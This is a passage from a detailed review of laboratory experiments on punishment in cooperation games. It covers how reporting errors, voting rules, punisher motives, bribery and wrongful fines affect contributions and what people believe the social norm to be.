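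The average fine on a recorded free rider was far below the 35 points gained by keeping the money, so the average threat of a fine does not explain why voting groups gave more. That average includes groups in which hardly anyone gave and nobody voted for fines. Contributors with a false record were more likely to be in cooperative groups, and they lost roughly 18 points under voting, judging by the published averages. A lone free rider in such a group probably faced a similar fine, twice the average but only half the gain. Ambrus and Greiner attribute the success of voting mainly to the closer connection between what people did and whether the group fined them.

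The randomly chosen decision-makers punished almost twice as much as players who fined individually, but contributions rose no further than under individual fines. The decision-makers were group members who also contributed, and they often fined other contributors, while the outside authority in Bonn seldom did. A single punisher is therefore not enough to stop antisocial punishment, and it seems to matter more that the punisher takes no part in the game.

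Ambrus and Greiner ran no groups without fines, so the experiment can't show whether voting on faulty records is better than no punishment. Groups without fines would match the voting groups' 57.97 points if they gave about a third of their money. Such groups gave less than that in the fifty-round experiment and more in Fehr and Gächter's experiment with fixed groups.

### When a vote makes things worse

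van Miltenburg and colleagues did include rounds without fines, and they found that requiring agreement hurt cooperation when reports were unreliable. Their 252 participants in Utrecht played the six-person game described earlier, in which each player gives all or nothing and, in half the sessions, misreads 20 percent of the others' decisions. The computer formed new groups every round. After 15 rounds without fines, players could propose fines for another 15. Depending on the condition, a fine took effect if one, two or three players proposed it for the same person. A proposal without enough backers cost nothing, and nobody else heard about it.

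The table compares each rule with the rounds without fines. Full cooperation would earn each player 28 units more per round than no cooperation.

| Reports | Backers needed | Change in cooperation (percentage points) | Change in earnings (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | +42 | +2.9 |
| Exact | 2 | +71 | +12.6 |
| Exact | 3 | +77 | +16.9 |
| 20% error | 1 | +30 | −1.7 |
| 20% error | 2 | −3 | −2.6 |
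| 20% error | 3 | +4 | −1.3 |

When reports could be wrong, players earned less under every rule than they did without fines. The one-backer rule raised cooperation by 30 points, which is worth about 8.4 units a round, but its fines must have destroyed about 10. Fines destroyed much less under the two- and three-backer rules, but cooperation was about the same as without fines.

van Miltenburg and colleagues had expected the two-backer rule to do best under noise, because it takes two simultaneous mistakes to fine a contributor. They assumed that people would be at least as ready to fine when a rule protected the innocent. Instead, when reports were wrong, players were 29 percentage points less likely to propose fining an apparent free rider under the two-backer rule than under the one-backer rule. With exact reports they were 51 points more likely. As in the example of Dov's four co-players,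 a vote strips out most justified fines once too few people support them.

van Miltenburg and colleagues list five differences from Ambrus and Greiner's design, which they knew from a 2015 version:

| | Sydney | Utrecht |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Five people, together for all 20 rounds | Six people, regrouped every round |
| Error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Direction of error | Contributors can look like free riders | Also the reverse |
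| Who sees an error | Everyone sees the same record | Each player sees a separate report |
| Who pays for a collective fine | All the other members | Only those who proposed it |

They think the smaller groups, repeated play, lower error rate and accurate records of free riding all made cooperation easier in Sydney. That is plausible, but a whole group's information in Utrecht was not much worse. If all five others had voted according to what their screens showed, a three-backer rule would have fined a real free rider 94 percent of the time and a contributor 6 percent of the time, compared with 100 and 10 percent in Sydney. The problem was that few people proposed fines. If exactly three of the five are willing, all three see a real free rider correctly only 51 percent of the time, so about half of free riders are not fined.

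Two features missing from the list may have helped people in Sydney agree. Each player kept the same on-screen number throughout, so the others could wait to see whether a bad record was repeated. A consistent contributor gets two false records in a row only 1 percent of the time. Players in Sydney also saw the votes cast in their group, whereas players in Utrecht could not see each other's failed proposals. Someone in Utrecht whose proposed fine never took effect could not know whether others had tried as well, and might have concluded that nobody else cared.

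The rules may not have caused the whole difference in Utrecht. Each session counts as roughly one observation, and only two sessions started with each rule under each kind of report. Every session switched to another rule after the first 15 rounds with fines, but cooperation stayed about the same. If behavior depends that heavily on how a session begins, an unlucky start in two sessions could make a rule look bad. The gaps of around 70 percentage points between exact and unreliable reports are too wide for unlucky starts to explain entirely, but the ranking of the rules under noise is less certain. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the small gap between the two- and three-backer rules disappears in the more conservative analysis.

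A group can also punish without relying on reports about individuals. Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer (2018), in *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed players unreliable reports of each contribution but the exact total. Players could commit in advance to punishing the whole group if the total fell short of a target, and cooperation was higher with collective punishment. Such a rule never acts on a false report, but if one member gives nothing and the total falls short, it also punishes those who contributed.

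### Groups that choose their punisher

People might learn to choose the punishment systems that errors harm least. *Governing Collective Action in the Face of Observational Error* (Markussen, Putterman and Wang, 2017) studied how fixed groups of five in Hangzhou, China, voted between two systems after trying both. Each player either kept 20 units or gave them to the group, and each unit given returned 0.4 to every member. Under peer punishment, a player could spend one unit to take 4 from another member. Under the other system, the computer took 16 units from everyone recorded as giving nothing, and each player paid a fee of 3 units a round for the system. The groups played four rounds without punishment, four with peer punishment and four with the computer. They then held four votes, each followed by four rounds under the winning system.

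In some conditions, 10 percent of all decisions appeared wrongly in the record, in both directions. Depending on the condition, the errors affected peer punishment, the computer, both or neither. The table shows the results for 47 groups. A player earned 20 units if nobody gave anything, and 40 if everyone gave everything and there were no fines or fees.

| Where records contain errors | Groups choosing the computer | Average earnings, peer punishment | Average earnings, computer |
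|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | about 50% | 33.9 | 34.8 |
| Peer punishment only | over 90% | 25.3 | 35.7 |
| Computer only | about 30% | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| Both | about 70% | 27.9 | 30.5 |

Groups clearly preferred the system with the more accurate records, and votes differed strongly between the two conditions in which only one system had errors (p < 0.005 over all four votes). The more surprising claim, that errors reduce support for peer punishment more than support for the computer, has weaker evidence and rests on two comparisons. Errors in peer punishment alone shifted about 40 percent of groups towards the computer, while errors in the computer alone shifted only about 20 percent the other way. When both systems had errors, the share of groups choosing the computer was about 20 points higher than when neither did. Neither of the two 20-point shifts is significant over all four votes (p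 = 0.30 and 0.33). In a parallel experiment where players could give any amount, the shift towards the computer when both systems had errors was significant in the last two votes.

Small shifts in individual votes can also produce larger shifts in group outcomes. If five people vote independently and each has a 61 percent chance of choosing the computer, it wins about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when each voter is evenly split. A 20-point change in the share of groups choosing the computer can therefore come from about one voter in nine changing sides.

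Errors reduced earnings by about 20 percent under peer punishment and about 12 percent under the computer. The computer's fine was just large enough to make free riding unprofitable at a 10 percent error rate, because it lowered the gain from free riding by 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 units, and free riding gained 12. Peer punishment did not guarantee a large enough fine. With exact records, peer fines cost a free rider 11.2 units more than a contributor, but with errors the difference fell to 6.8. Misreported decisions alone would have reduced it to about 9, so the rest of the drop came from people fining differently.

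In the four rounds when every group had to use peer punishment, contributors spent about 40 percent less on fining apparent free riders if the records could be wrong. Markussen and colleagues call this reluctance to fine someone who may be innocent "scruples". Players in the earlier Bonn experiment on observation noise also fined less for each unit of apparent shortfall, though they fined more in total.

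With errors, groups using peer punishment earned significantly less (p = 0.01) than they had in the opening rounds, which had no fines, while groups using the computer earned about the same. The comparison favors the opening rounds more than it appears to, because there were only four of them and most players were already free riding by the fourth.

About half of the effect of errors on the votes remains after Markussen and colleagues control for what each group had earned under each system. They argue that people dislike having to decide whether to fine someone who may be innocent, and mind an unjust fine more if it comes from a neighbor than from an impersonal system, but they did not ask players about either feeling. The remaining effect could also be expected from voters who care only about money, if a few rounds of past earnings are a poor guide to what they expect to earn next. Players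 who knew that one system would keep making mistakes had good reason to expect less from it, whatever they had earned so far.

The computer in Hangzhou always followed its records, and neither scruples nor revenge could affect its decisions, so its results are weak evidence about an authority with discretion. In Bonn, where a person held the power to punish, wrong reports lowered contributions about as much as they did under peer punishment.

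### Fining the innocent or missing the guilty

An error can lead to a wrongful fine on a contributor or to a missed fine on a free rider. Legal tradition treats wrongful punishment as worse, but the standard economic theory of deterrence treats them alike. If a contributor has a chance *w* of being fined, a free rider has a chance *m* of escaping, and the fine is *f*, then free riding costs

(1 − m) × f − w × f = (1 − m − w) × f

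more in expected fines than contributing. One more point of either chance weakens deterrence by the same amount. The formula assumes that people care only about average earnings.

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) shows why risk aversion breaks this symmetry. A person who is wrongly fined has not gained from breaking the rule, so he has less money than a rule-breaker and the same fine hurts him more. Suppose Dov's utility is the square root of his money. Giving leaves him with 20 units, free riding leaves him with 25, and a fine takes 6. Falling from 20 to 14 hurts him about 14 percent more than falling from 25 to 19, so a given chance of a wrongful fine weakens his incentive to give by about 14 percent more than the same chance of a missed fine.

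Rizzolli and Stanca ran two experiments in which participants could steal from one another, and varied the odds that a thief would escape a fine or an innocent person would be fined. Both errors increased stealing, and wrongful fines increased it more. The difference disappeared when the researchers set the odds so that the gain from stealing, after allowing for risk aversion, was the same under either error. They therefore found no need for a further explanation, such as a special dislike of losses or of unjust punishment.

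*Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014 working paper, journal version 2016) compared two kinds of error in a public goods game with automatic fines and found no difference in their effect on contributions. The fine was 60 or 80 percent of the money a player kept, and errors occurred 25 or 50 percent of the time. One kind of error fined players as if they had kept everything, whatever they gave, and the other let them escape the fine. With either kind of error, an 80 percent fine and a 25 percent error rate amount to an average fine of 60 percent on each extra unit kept.

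Contributions fell as errors became more frequent. They fell most when a fine would have deterred selfish players without errors but not with them, though they also fell when the fine was too small even without errors. The two kinds of error had equal effects. This does not contradict Rizzolli and Stanca's result, because an experiment with modest stakes could easily miss the difference if risk aversion makes wrongful fines only about a tenth worse.

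Even when wrongful and missed fines affect contributions equally, wrongful fines do more harm because they take money from people who did nothing wrong. With an 80 percent fine and a 25 percent error rate, players who give the same amount in both cases end up poorer under wrongful fines, on average by a fifth of their starting money. The difference matters most when everyone contributes, because wrongful fines continue even then, as they do in Murase's models of reputation.

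Wrongful fines can also do more harm when a person has to impose them. Markussen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber in which one participant monitored the others and decided whom to punish. The two kinds of error had similar effects at first, but contributions later fell faster when innocent people could look guilty, because monitors, like participants in Hangzhou, punished less often when they might be punishing the wrong person. This protected free riders as well.

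If people fear a large penalty, missed fines weaken deterrence less than the average fine suggests. In a speeding experiment by DeAngelo and Charness, summarized in the same working paper, a severe fine with a low chance of detection deterred more than a mild fine with a higher chance and the same average cost. Qin and Wang's rare, large fine worked less well than a more likely one, but it fell on the lowest contributor in a group, so whether someone could avoid it depended on what the others gave.

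Markussen, Putterman and Tyran also asked which error people would pay to prevent. Participants offered more to prevent wrongful fines than missed ones, but the difference was no larger than the money at stake justified. They showed no additional dislike of punishing the innocent. This seems to conflict with the claim from Hangzhou that people dislike errors beyond what those errors cost them. The fines in the judicial-error experiment were automatic, so both could be right if people resent an unjust fine from another player but accept one from a machine. An experiment could test this by offering groups two systems with identical errors and average earnings, varying only whether a person or a computer imposes the fine.

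## Evidence on what a sanction tells people about the norm

People who resent an unjust fine from another player but accept the same loss from a machine are reacting to what the fine means as well as to the loss. Salahshour and colleagues rely on this when they argue that random error weakens the link between sanctions and norms. Their argument depends on people normally learning the norm from fines, and on random error making fines worse at teaching it. Several experiments with error-free fines give fairly good evidence that people learn the norm this way, but there is almost no evidence on how random error affects that learning.

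Researchers usually measure a norm by asking people what they think is right, what they believe most others think is right, and what they expect others to do. Researchers call the belief about others' approval the injunctive norm and the belief about others' behavior the descriptive norm, and a social norm requires both.

### Fines with and without a stated rule

*Punish and Voice* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2013) compared fines with messages. Each condition had twelve fixed groups of four, whose members played 30 rounds and could each contribute up to 20 units a round. Rounds 1 to 10 and 21 to 30 had no fines or messages. In rounds 11 to 20, members of some groups could fine each other, with each unit spent taking 3 from the target. Members of other groups could send free messages that named an amount "one should contribute" and gave one of three reasons: everyone would be better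 off, it was the right thing to do, or there would be consequences otherwise. Members of a third set of groups could do both. The table shows average contributions.

| Options in rounds 11–20 | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Messages | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Fines and messages | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

Groups with both options gave the most and fined the least. They assigned 0.16 punishment points per player per round, compared with 1.24 in the groups that had only fines. Each point destroys 4 units, so they lost about 4.3 fewer units per player per round to fines, and they earned 31 percent more.

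Part of the gap in contributions existed before anyone could fine or send messages. In the first ten rounds, the groups that later had both options gave 2 units more than the groups that later had only fines, about half of the 3.8-unit gap in rounds 16 to 20. The last ten rounds, after the fines and messages stopped, are better evidence. The groups that had used both still gave slightly more than they had at the start, while those that had used only fines gave 2.5 units less than at the start. Contributions in the groups with both may have held up because players had come to accept a rule.

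Andrighetto and colleagues measured the norm by the amounts players demanded in their messages. Groups with only fines sent no messages, so the experiment has no measure of the norm in the one condition where fines alone could convey it. The messages also gave each group a number to agree on, which could help even people who felt no obligation to follow it. The researchers support their interpretation with a simulation that produces similar results, but the simulation assumes that messages make norms more prominent. They acknowledge that an earlier experiment by Janssen and colleagues found contrary evidence, with cooperation lasting longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment.

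In *Deviant or Wrong?*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2021) stated the norm themselves instead of leaving it to the players. They had 418 people at the University of Pennsylvania play ten rounds of a trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. Investors could send none, 4 or all of their 8 units. They could also ask for at least half of the tripled amount back, and nearly always did. In three of the six conditions, a trustee who ignored the request lost 5 units. Returning half cost the trustee 6 units after a transfer of 4 and 12 after a transfer of 8, so a selfish trustee would return nothing and pay the fine.

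In some conditions the instructions said that most people in an earlier survey thought trustees should return at least half. In others they said that most trustees in an earlier experiment had done so. The table shows the share of the tripled money that trustees returned.

| Condition | Investor sent 4 | Investor sent 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine, no information | 28.7% | 36.5% |
| What most people approve of | 23.7% | 30.5% |
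| What most trustees did | 23.3% | 30.9% |
| Fine | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| Fine and what most people approve of | 42.7% | 31.6% |
| Fine and what most trustees did | 32.1% | 22.2% |

After the smaller transfer, a fine combined with information about what people approve of raised returns by 14 percentage points, but neither had a significant effect alone. A regression that accounts for each trustee's repeated choices gives nearly the same figure, 13 points with a standard error of 5.7. Investors learned what trustees had returned only after the last round, so one trustee's choices could not influence another's, which makes it more reasonable to count each person as a separate observation here than in a public goods game.

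After the larger transfer, the same combination had no effect, and a fine together with information about what most trustees did raised the share of trustees who returned nothing from 26 to 52 percent. Bicchieri and colleagues think that trustees doubted whether the information applied to them, since it didn't say how much the earlier trustees had received, and so saw the fine as unjustified. A follow-up experiment on how people read the messages supports this. A fine that people can't connect to a rule they accept can therefore be worse than no fine. Salahshour and colleagues attribute this kind of damage to noise.

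In 2020, Bicchieri and colleagues also measured the norm directly by asking 178 students from the same university what trustees should do, what most trustees had done and what most other students would say they should do. For the smaller transfer, 57 percent expected most others to approve of returning at least what the investor had sent but less than half of the tripled amount. The request for half therefore exceeded the prevailing norm, yet trustees complied more often when a fine and a statement of approval backed it. For the larger transfer, 53 percent expected most others to say that trustees should return at least half, but only 21 percent thought that most had done so. These students judged a version of the game without fines, so their answers don't show whether a fine changes what people believe about the norm.

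### Whose interest the fine serves

Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue (2022), in *Norm-Signalling Punishment*, measured beliefs about the norm with and without a fee. In their online experiment, 883 participants played in groups of three. An agent chose between a project that paid everyone £8 and an unequal one that paid the agent and one other person £12 and the third £6. Before the choice, another player, the principal, could attach a fee to the unequal project, which would charge each of the two people who gained from it £2. In one version the unequal project left out the principal, so the fee protected the principal's own income. In the other it left out a bystander, and the principal gave up money by imposing the fee. In both versions the agent earned £12 from the unequal project without the fee and £10 with it, so the equal project never paid the agent the most.

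Before learning that they would play the bystander, 292 participants rated how appropriate each choice was on a five-point scale, and could earn £1 by guessing the most common rating in an earlier session. They also estimated how many agents had chosen each project. The table reports the stigma of the unequal project, which is the equal project's average rating minus the unequal project's.

| | Fee protects the punisher: no fee | Fee protects the punisher: fee | Fee protects a bystander: no fee | Fee protects a bystander: fee |
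|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stigma, own opinion | 1.75 | 0.73 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| Stigma, expected opinion of others | 1.76 | 0.62 | 1.11 | 1.41 |
| Agents expected to choose equally | 42% | 40% | 30% | 51% |
| Agents who did | 47% | 48% | 39% | 55% |

When the fee protected a bystander, people expected others to disapprove more of the unequal choice, and more agents chose the equal project. When it protected the punisher, this expected disapproval fell by more than half and choices hardly changed. Thirteen percent of agents chose the equal project without the fee and the unequal one with it when the fee protected the punisher, compared with 4 percent when it protected a bystander. Both fees cost the agent the same amount, so the amount can't explain the difference.

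Nearly half of the contrast in expected opinion comes from the cases without a fee, where the stigma was 1.76 in one version and 1.11 in the other. A principal who could have protected a bystander and didn't may have seemed to permit the unequal choice. Likewise, if a fine fails and the target doesn't know it, the punisher could seem to permit the target's behavior.

The experiment differs from a public goods game in ways that limit the comparison. The unequal project raised the group's total from £24 to £30, while free riding lowers it. The raters considered the choices with and without a fee in turn, which encourages people to look for a difference, and none had just received a fine.

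Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, also varied the punisher's motive, by paying people to punish. One player had $20 and could keep it or split it equally with a receiver, and a third player could then take away $5 or $10. In their first experiment, with 950 participants, 58 percent split the money when there was no punisher and 59 percent when the punisher was unpaid. When the player knew the punisher would receive a bonus for punishing, 49 percent split it. These percentages follow from the average earnings Alam and Rai report for the receivers.

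Weaker deterrence doesn't explain the drop. In a second experiment, with repeated rounds, paid punishers fined 72 percent of players who kept the money and 23 percent of those who shared it, while unpaid punishers fined 51 and 8 percent. With a $10 fine, keeping the money cost $4.90 more in expected fines than sharing it when punishers were paid, and $4.30 more when they weren't. Despite this slightly stronger deterrence, players shared less with paid punishers from the first round, before any punisher had fined anyone.

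In a third experiment, the computer fined everyone who kept the money and nobody who shared it. Sharing rose over eight rounds at about the same rate whether or not players thought the punisher was paid, so experience didn't close the gap between the two groups. In a fourth experiment, the rules allowed fines only on people who kept the money, and whether the punisher was paid made almost no difference.

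Alam and Rai conclude that paying punishers makes fines a poorer guide to the punisher's intentions and to the norm. Their evidence on norms comes from 403 people who read a description of the game without playing it. When the punisher was paid, 72 percent said the game's purpose was to maximize earnings rather than reach a fair outcome, compared with 53 percent when the punisher was unpaid. Their answers concern the game's purpose, not whether people ought to share. The rule that protected sharers could have worked by removing the fear of an undeserved fine or by showing what the norm was, and Alam and Rai acknowledge that they can't separate the two.

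Their result is still the closest recent parallel to noisy punishment, because the possibility of an undeserved fine reduced cooperation even among people who never received one. Wrong reports about contributions also make undeserved fines possible, but a random multiplier does so only if it makes other players more willing to fine contributors.

### Fines that uphold a harmful rule

Even a fine with a clear message doesn't necessarily help the group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) set the return in a public goods game so low that contributing didn't benefit the group. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each member could contribute up to 20 units a round. Depending on the condition, each unit returned 0.25 to every member, so the group broke even, or 0.2, so the group lost a fifth of the unit.

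| Return per unit | Contribution without fines | Contribution with fines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Fines raised contributions in both games. At a return of 0.2, the extra contributions cost each player 10.8 units over the whole game. The fines cost each player another 39 units in the first 19 rounds, as groups assigned an average of about 39 punishment points and each point destroyed 4 units.

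To find out whether a norm lay behind this, Abbink and colleagues had 115 other people read the instructions for the wasteful game and rate how socially appropriate each possible contribution was. A participant could earn $10 by choosing the most common rating, which gave people a reason to report what they thought others believed rather than their own opinion. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate, although it was best for the group. Most disapproved of giving nothing whether or not the instructions mentioned fines, so the norm did not depend on the fines.

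The fines may have sustained the norm. Some participants rated contributions for the last round after seeing what a real group had done in the first 19. Those who saw a game without fines disapproved of giving nothing significantly less than people who had seen no earlier rounds. Those who saw a game with fines disapproved only slightly less. The more punishment they had seen, the more strongly they condemned giving nothing (a rank correlation of −0.665 among 30 people).

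This is the best evidence that fines affect what people believe the norm to be, but it comes from a small sample. The 30 people saw only 15 groups, with two people seeing each group. Groups that fined more probably also contributed more, so an observer could have inferred what the group expected from the contributions alone. Abbink and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish a social norm from a moral conviction that people hold regardless of what others think.

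If random error weakens the link between fines and norms, it would weaken harmful norms too. A group like the ones in this experiment might lose less money if its members took less notice of fines, as long as they didn't respond to the error by fining more.

### Disapproval that costs nothing

If a fine worked only through its message, free disapproval would work just as well. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2024), in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, tested this over 40 rounds, using data they collected in 2012 and 2013. The players were 224 Canadian students in 56 fixed groups of four. Each player had 20 units a round, and every unit a player contributed returned 0.4 units to each group member. In some groups, members could pay to fine each other, and each unit spent reduced the target's earnings by 10 percent. In others, members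 could send up to 10 disapproval points, which were free and did not affect earnings. In a third set, members rated their disapproval but nobody else saw the ratings, and in a fourth they could do none of these things.

In the first seven rounds, contributions rose at about the same rate with fines and with public disapproval. They kept rising with fines but later fell with disapproval. In the last seven rounds, players who could fine each other gave 8.2 units more than those who could only express disapproval (p < 0.001). Players who could only express disapproval gave about as much as players with neither option. They had given about 2 units more per player early on, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.54).

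Players sent more disapproval points as contributions fell, which suggests that they still had a view of how much people ought to give and that others had learned to ignore it. Sparks and colleagues didn't ask players what they thought the norm was, so we can only guess that the norm outlasted people's willingness to follow it. If it did, the lower contributions in the 2022 experiment don't show that players there lost track of the norm.

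The groups that rated each other privately gave the most at the start, although nobody saw the ratings. Sparks and colleagues found that the first seven groups in that condition produced this result and the other seven did not, so they suspect chance. Chance can produce a difference large enough to look like a finding even with 12 to 16 groups in a condition, and several of the noise experiments had fewer.

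This experiment also suggests that telling free riders about failed attempts to fine them would show them that others disapproved. If most fines failed, though, they would probably learn to ignore this information. Telling them might therefore delay the decline that Sousa found at 20 percent enforcement without preventing it.

Other evidence is more favorable to messages. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, which compares fines with messages appealing to goodwill, concludes that the messages raise cooperation sooner and can leave groups better off for extended periods, although fines do better if the game is long enough. The experimenters restarted the game with messages but not with fines, which may have favored the messages. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested 360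 versions of the game with 7,100 participants and found that the extent to which longer games improve the results of punishment depends on whether groups can communicate. The effect of noise might therefore be weaker in groups whose members can explain their fines than in silent groups.

The review *Punishment* cites experiments in which free riders sometimes cooperated after light fines but not after harsh ones, so the cost of a fine alone doesn't explain how people respond to it.

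### Weak rule of law is not the same as noise

Salahshour and colleagues suggest that noise may help explain why people punish contributors more in some societies than in others. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. They found that people in some places fined only low contributors, while people in others fined high contributors just as much. In several places, this antisocial punishment was strong enough to cancel the gain in cooperation that fines usually bring. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* lists Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich among the places where students quickly learned to cooperate, and Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens among those where many paid to fine people more generous than themselves.

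Antisocial punishment was more common where civic norms and the rule of law were weaker. Herrmann and colleagues measured civic norms with survey questions about whether it can be justified to claim benefits one isn't entitled to, avoid a fare on public transport, or cheat on taxes. The link has exceptions. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China has little antisocial punishment even though it scores poorly on civil liberties and political rights, which are related to the rule of law.

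This correlation is not evidence that noise causes antisocial punishment. The fines in these experiments contained no random error, so noise could only have mattered through participants' experience elsewhere, such as with courts or police who punished people arbitrarily, and nobody measured that experience. The rule of law also correlates with many other things. *Cooperation, Bribery, and the Rule of Law* (Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.965 across countries between the rule of law and the control of corruption. A comparison of 16 places could not separate two measures that are so closely correlated. The correlation between the rule of law and civic norms was much lower, at 0.39 across 52 countries.

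Freidin and colleagues varied bribery and the limit on fines in a laboratory experiment with 244 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. The students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of three citizens and one official. Citizens could contribute up to 20 points to a pot that returned 0.39 points to each citizen for each point contributed. The official could then fine any citizen, at a cost of 2 points whatever the size of the fine. In half the groups, a citizen could first offer the official a bribe of 5 points, and an official who accepted it could not fine that citizen. In half the groups, a fine could not exceed what the citizen had kept back, so the official could not fine someone who had contributed everything. In the other groups, the official could take everything a citizen had kept back and earned from the pot.

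Contributions fell only when officials could both take bribes and fine high contributors heavily. Contributions in those groups were 3.9 points, or almost 40 percent, lower than in groups where officials could do neither.

The table shows the average fine per round in the groups where citizens could offer bribes. High contributors are those who gave at least their group's average.

| Citizen | Fines capped: no bribe offered | Fines capped: bribe offered | Fines not capped: no bribe offered | Fines not capped: bribe offered |
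|---|---|---|---|---|
| High contributor | 1.2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Low contributor | 6.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Without the cap, a citizen who gave a lot and offered no bribe lost about 4.5 points a round, more than a low contributor who did offer one. For citizens who offered no bribe, giving less than average added 5.3 points to their fines when fines were capped but only 2.8 when they weren't, so uncapped fines deterred less. With the cap, a fine always meant that the citizen had kept something back, and high contributors raised their next contribution by about 0.48 points for each point they had lost. Without the cap, a fine might have been a demand for a bribe, and high contributors raised their next contribution by only 0.06 points for each point lost and became more likely to offer a bribe.

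The eightfold difference in the responses is what one would expect if people learn less about the norm from a fine whose purpose is unclear. It doesn't prove this, because officials chose whom to fine, and the capped and uncapped fines may have gone to different kinds of people. The fines also contained no random error. Officials who misuse their power can produce the pattern that Herrmann and colleagues found, so weak institutions may lead to more antisocial punishment for reasons unrelated to noise.

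### Norms under uncertainty, and the missing experiment

De Geest and Kingsley come closest to measuring norms under uncertainty, since players in one of their two conditions could not see which group members were rich and which were poor. Instead of asking players about the norm, they inferred it for each kind of player by searching for the contribution below which fines became noticeably more likely. The 19 groups played 50 rounds, which gave norms time to settle.

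When everyone could see who was rich, these estimates were 9 of 10 units for poor players and 29 of 30 for rich ones, whether the person fining was rich or poor. The norm was to give everything. When incomes were hidden, a contribution of 10 or less could have come from either kind of player. In that range, poor players fined as if the norm was 9, and rich players as if it was 1. For contributions above 10, which only a rich player could make, poor players fined as if the norm was 28, and rich players as if it was 25. Rich players also fined less often when incomes were hidden (about 8 percent of cases) than when they were visible (15 percent).

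De Geest and Kingsley conclude that hidden incomes left the norm unchanged and affected only how people enforced it. The estimate of 1 for rich players fits this poorly, and their statistical model also identified a single norm less clearly when incomes were hidden. A more basic problem is that different norms can produce the same fines. Ana may believe that a rich player should give 30 but let a contribution of 10 pass because it might be a poor player's whole income. Her fines would look the same as those of someone who thinks 10 is enough for anyone. Random error in reports causes the same problem, so a researcher who inferred the norm from fines could not tell whether people were unsure about a player's income or contribution, or unsure about the norm itself.

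Nobody appears to have asked people what the norm is after they gave or received fines that contained random error. *Risk and Retribution* shows how people's norms affect the punishment they choose, but not the reverse.

The missing experiment could use Ana's game with fixed groups and four conditions: no fines, exact fines, fines with a random multiplier, and exact fines based on reports that are sometimes wrong. Before the first round and after the last, players would rate how appropriate each possible contribution from 0 to 10 is, earning money for matching the most common rating. They would also guess what the others would give. If random error hides the norm, players with noisy fines should disagree more by the end about which contributions are appropriate than players with exact fines. If noise affects contributions only by changing costs or misdirecting fines, the ratings should stay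 similar while contributions fall.

Low contributions would complicate this comparison, because people learn about norms from what others give as well as from fines. Using observers, as Abbink and colleagues did, could avoid this problem. Each observer could read about a group in which Dov gives 2 units, the others give 10, and Ana spends 2 units on fining him. Some would read that he loses the expected 6 units, some 11 and some 1. If their ratings differed, only the random part of the fine could be the cause. A cheaper version could use the public data from the 80 groups in the 2022 experiment, though the histories of those groups differ in far more than the size of the fines.

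Asking players about norms could also change how they play. Nosenzo and colleagues questioned only future bystanders because they worried that asking the other players would make them more likely to follow the norms. Some groups in each condition would therefore need to play without the questions, so that the experimenter could check whether asking raised contributions.
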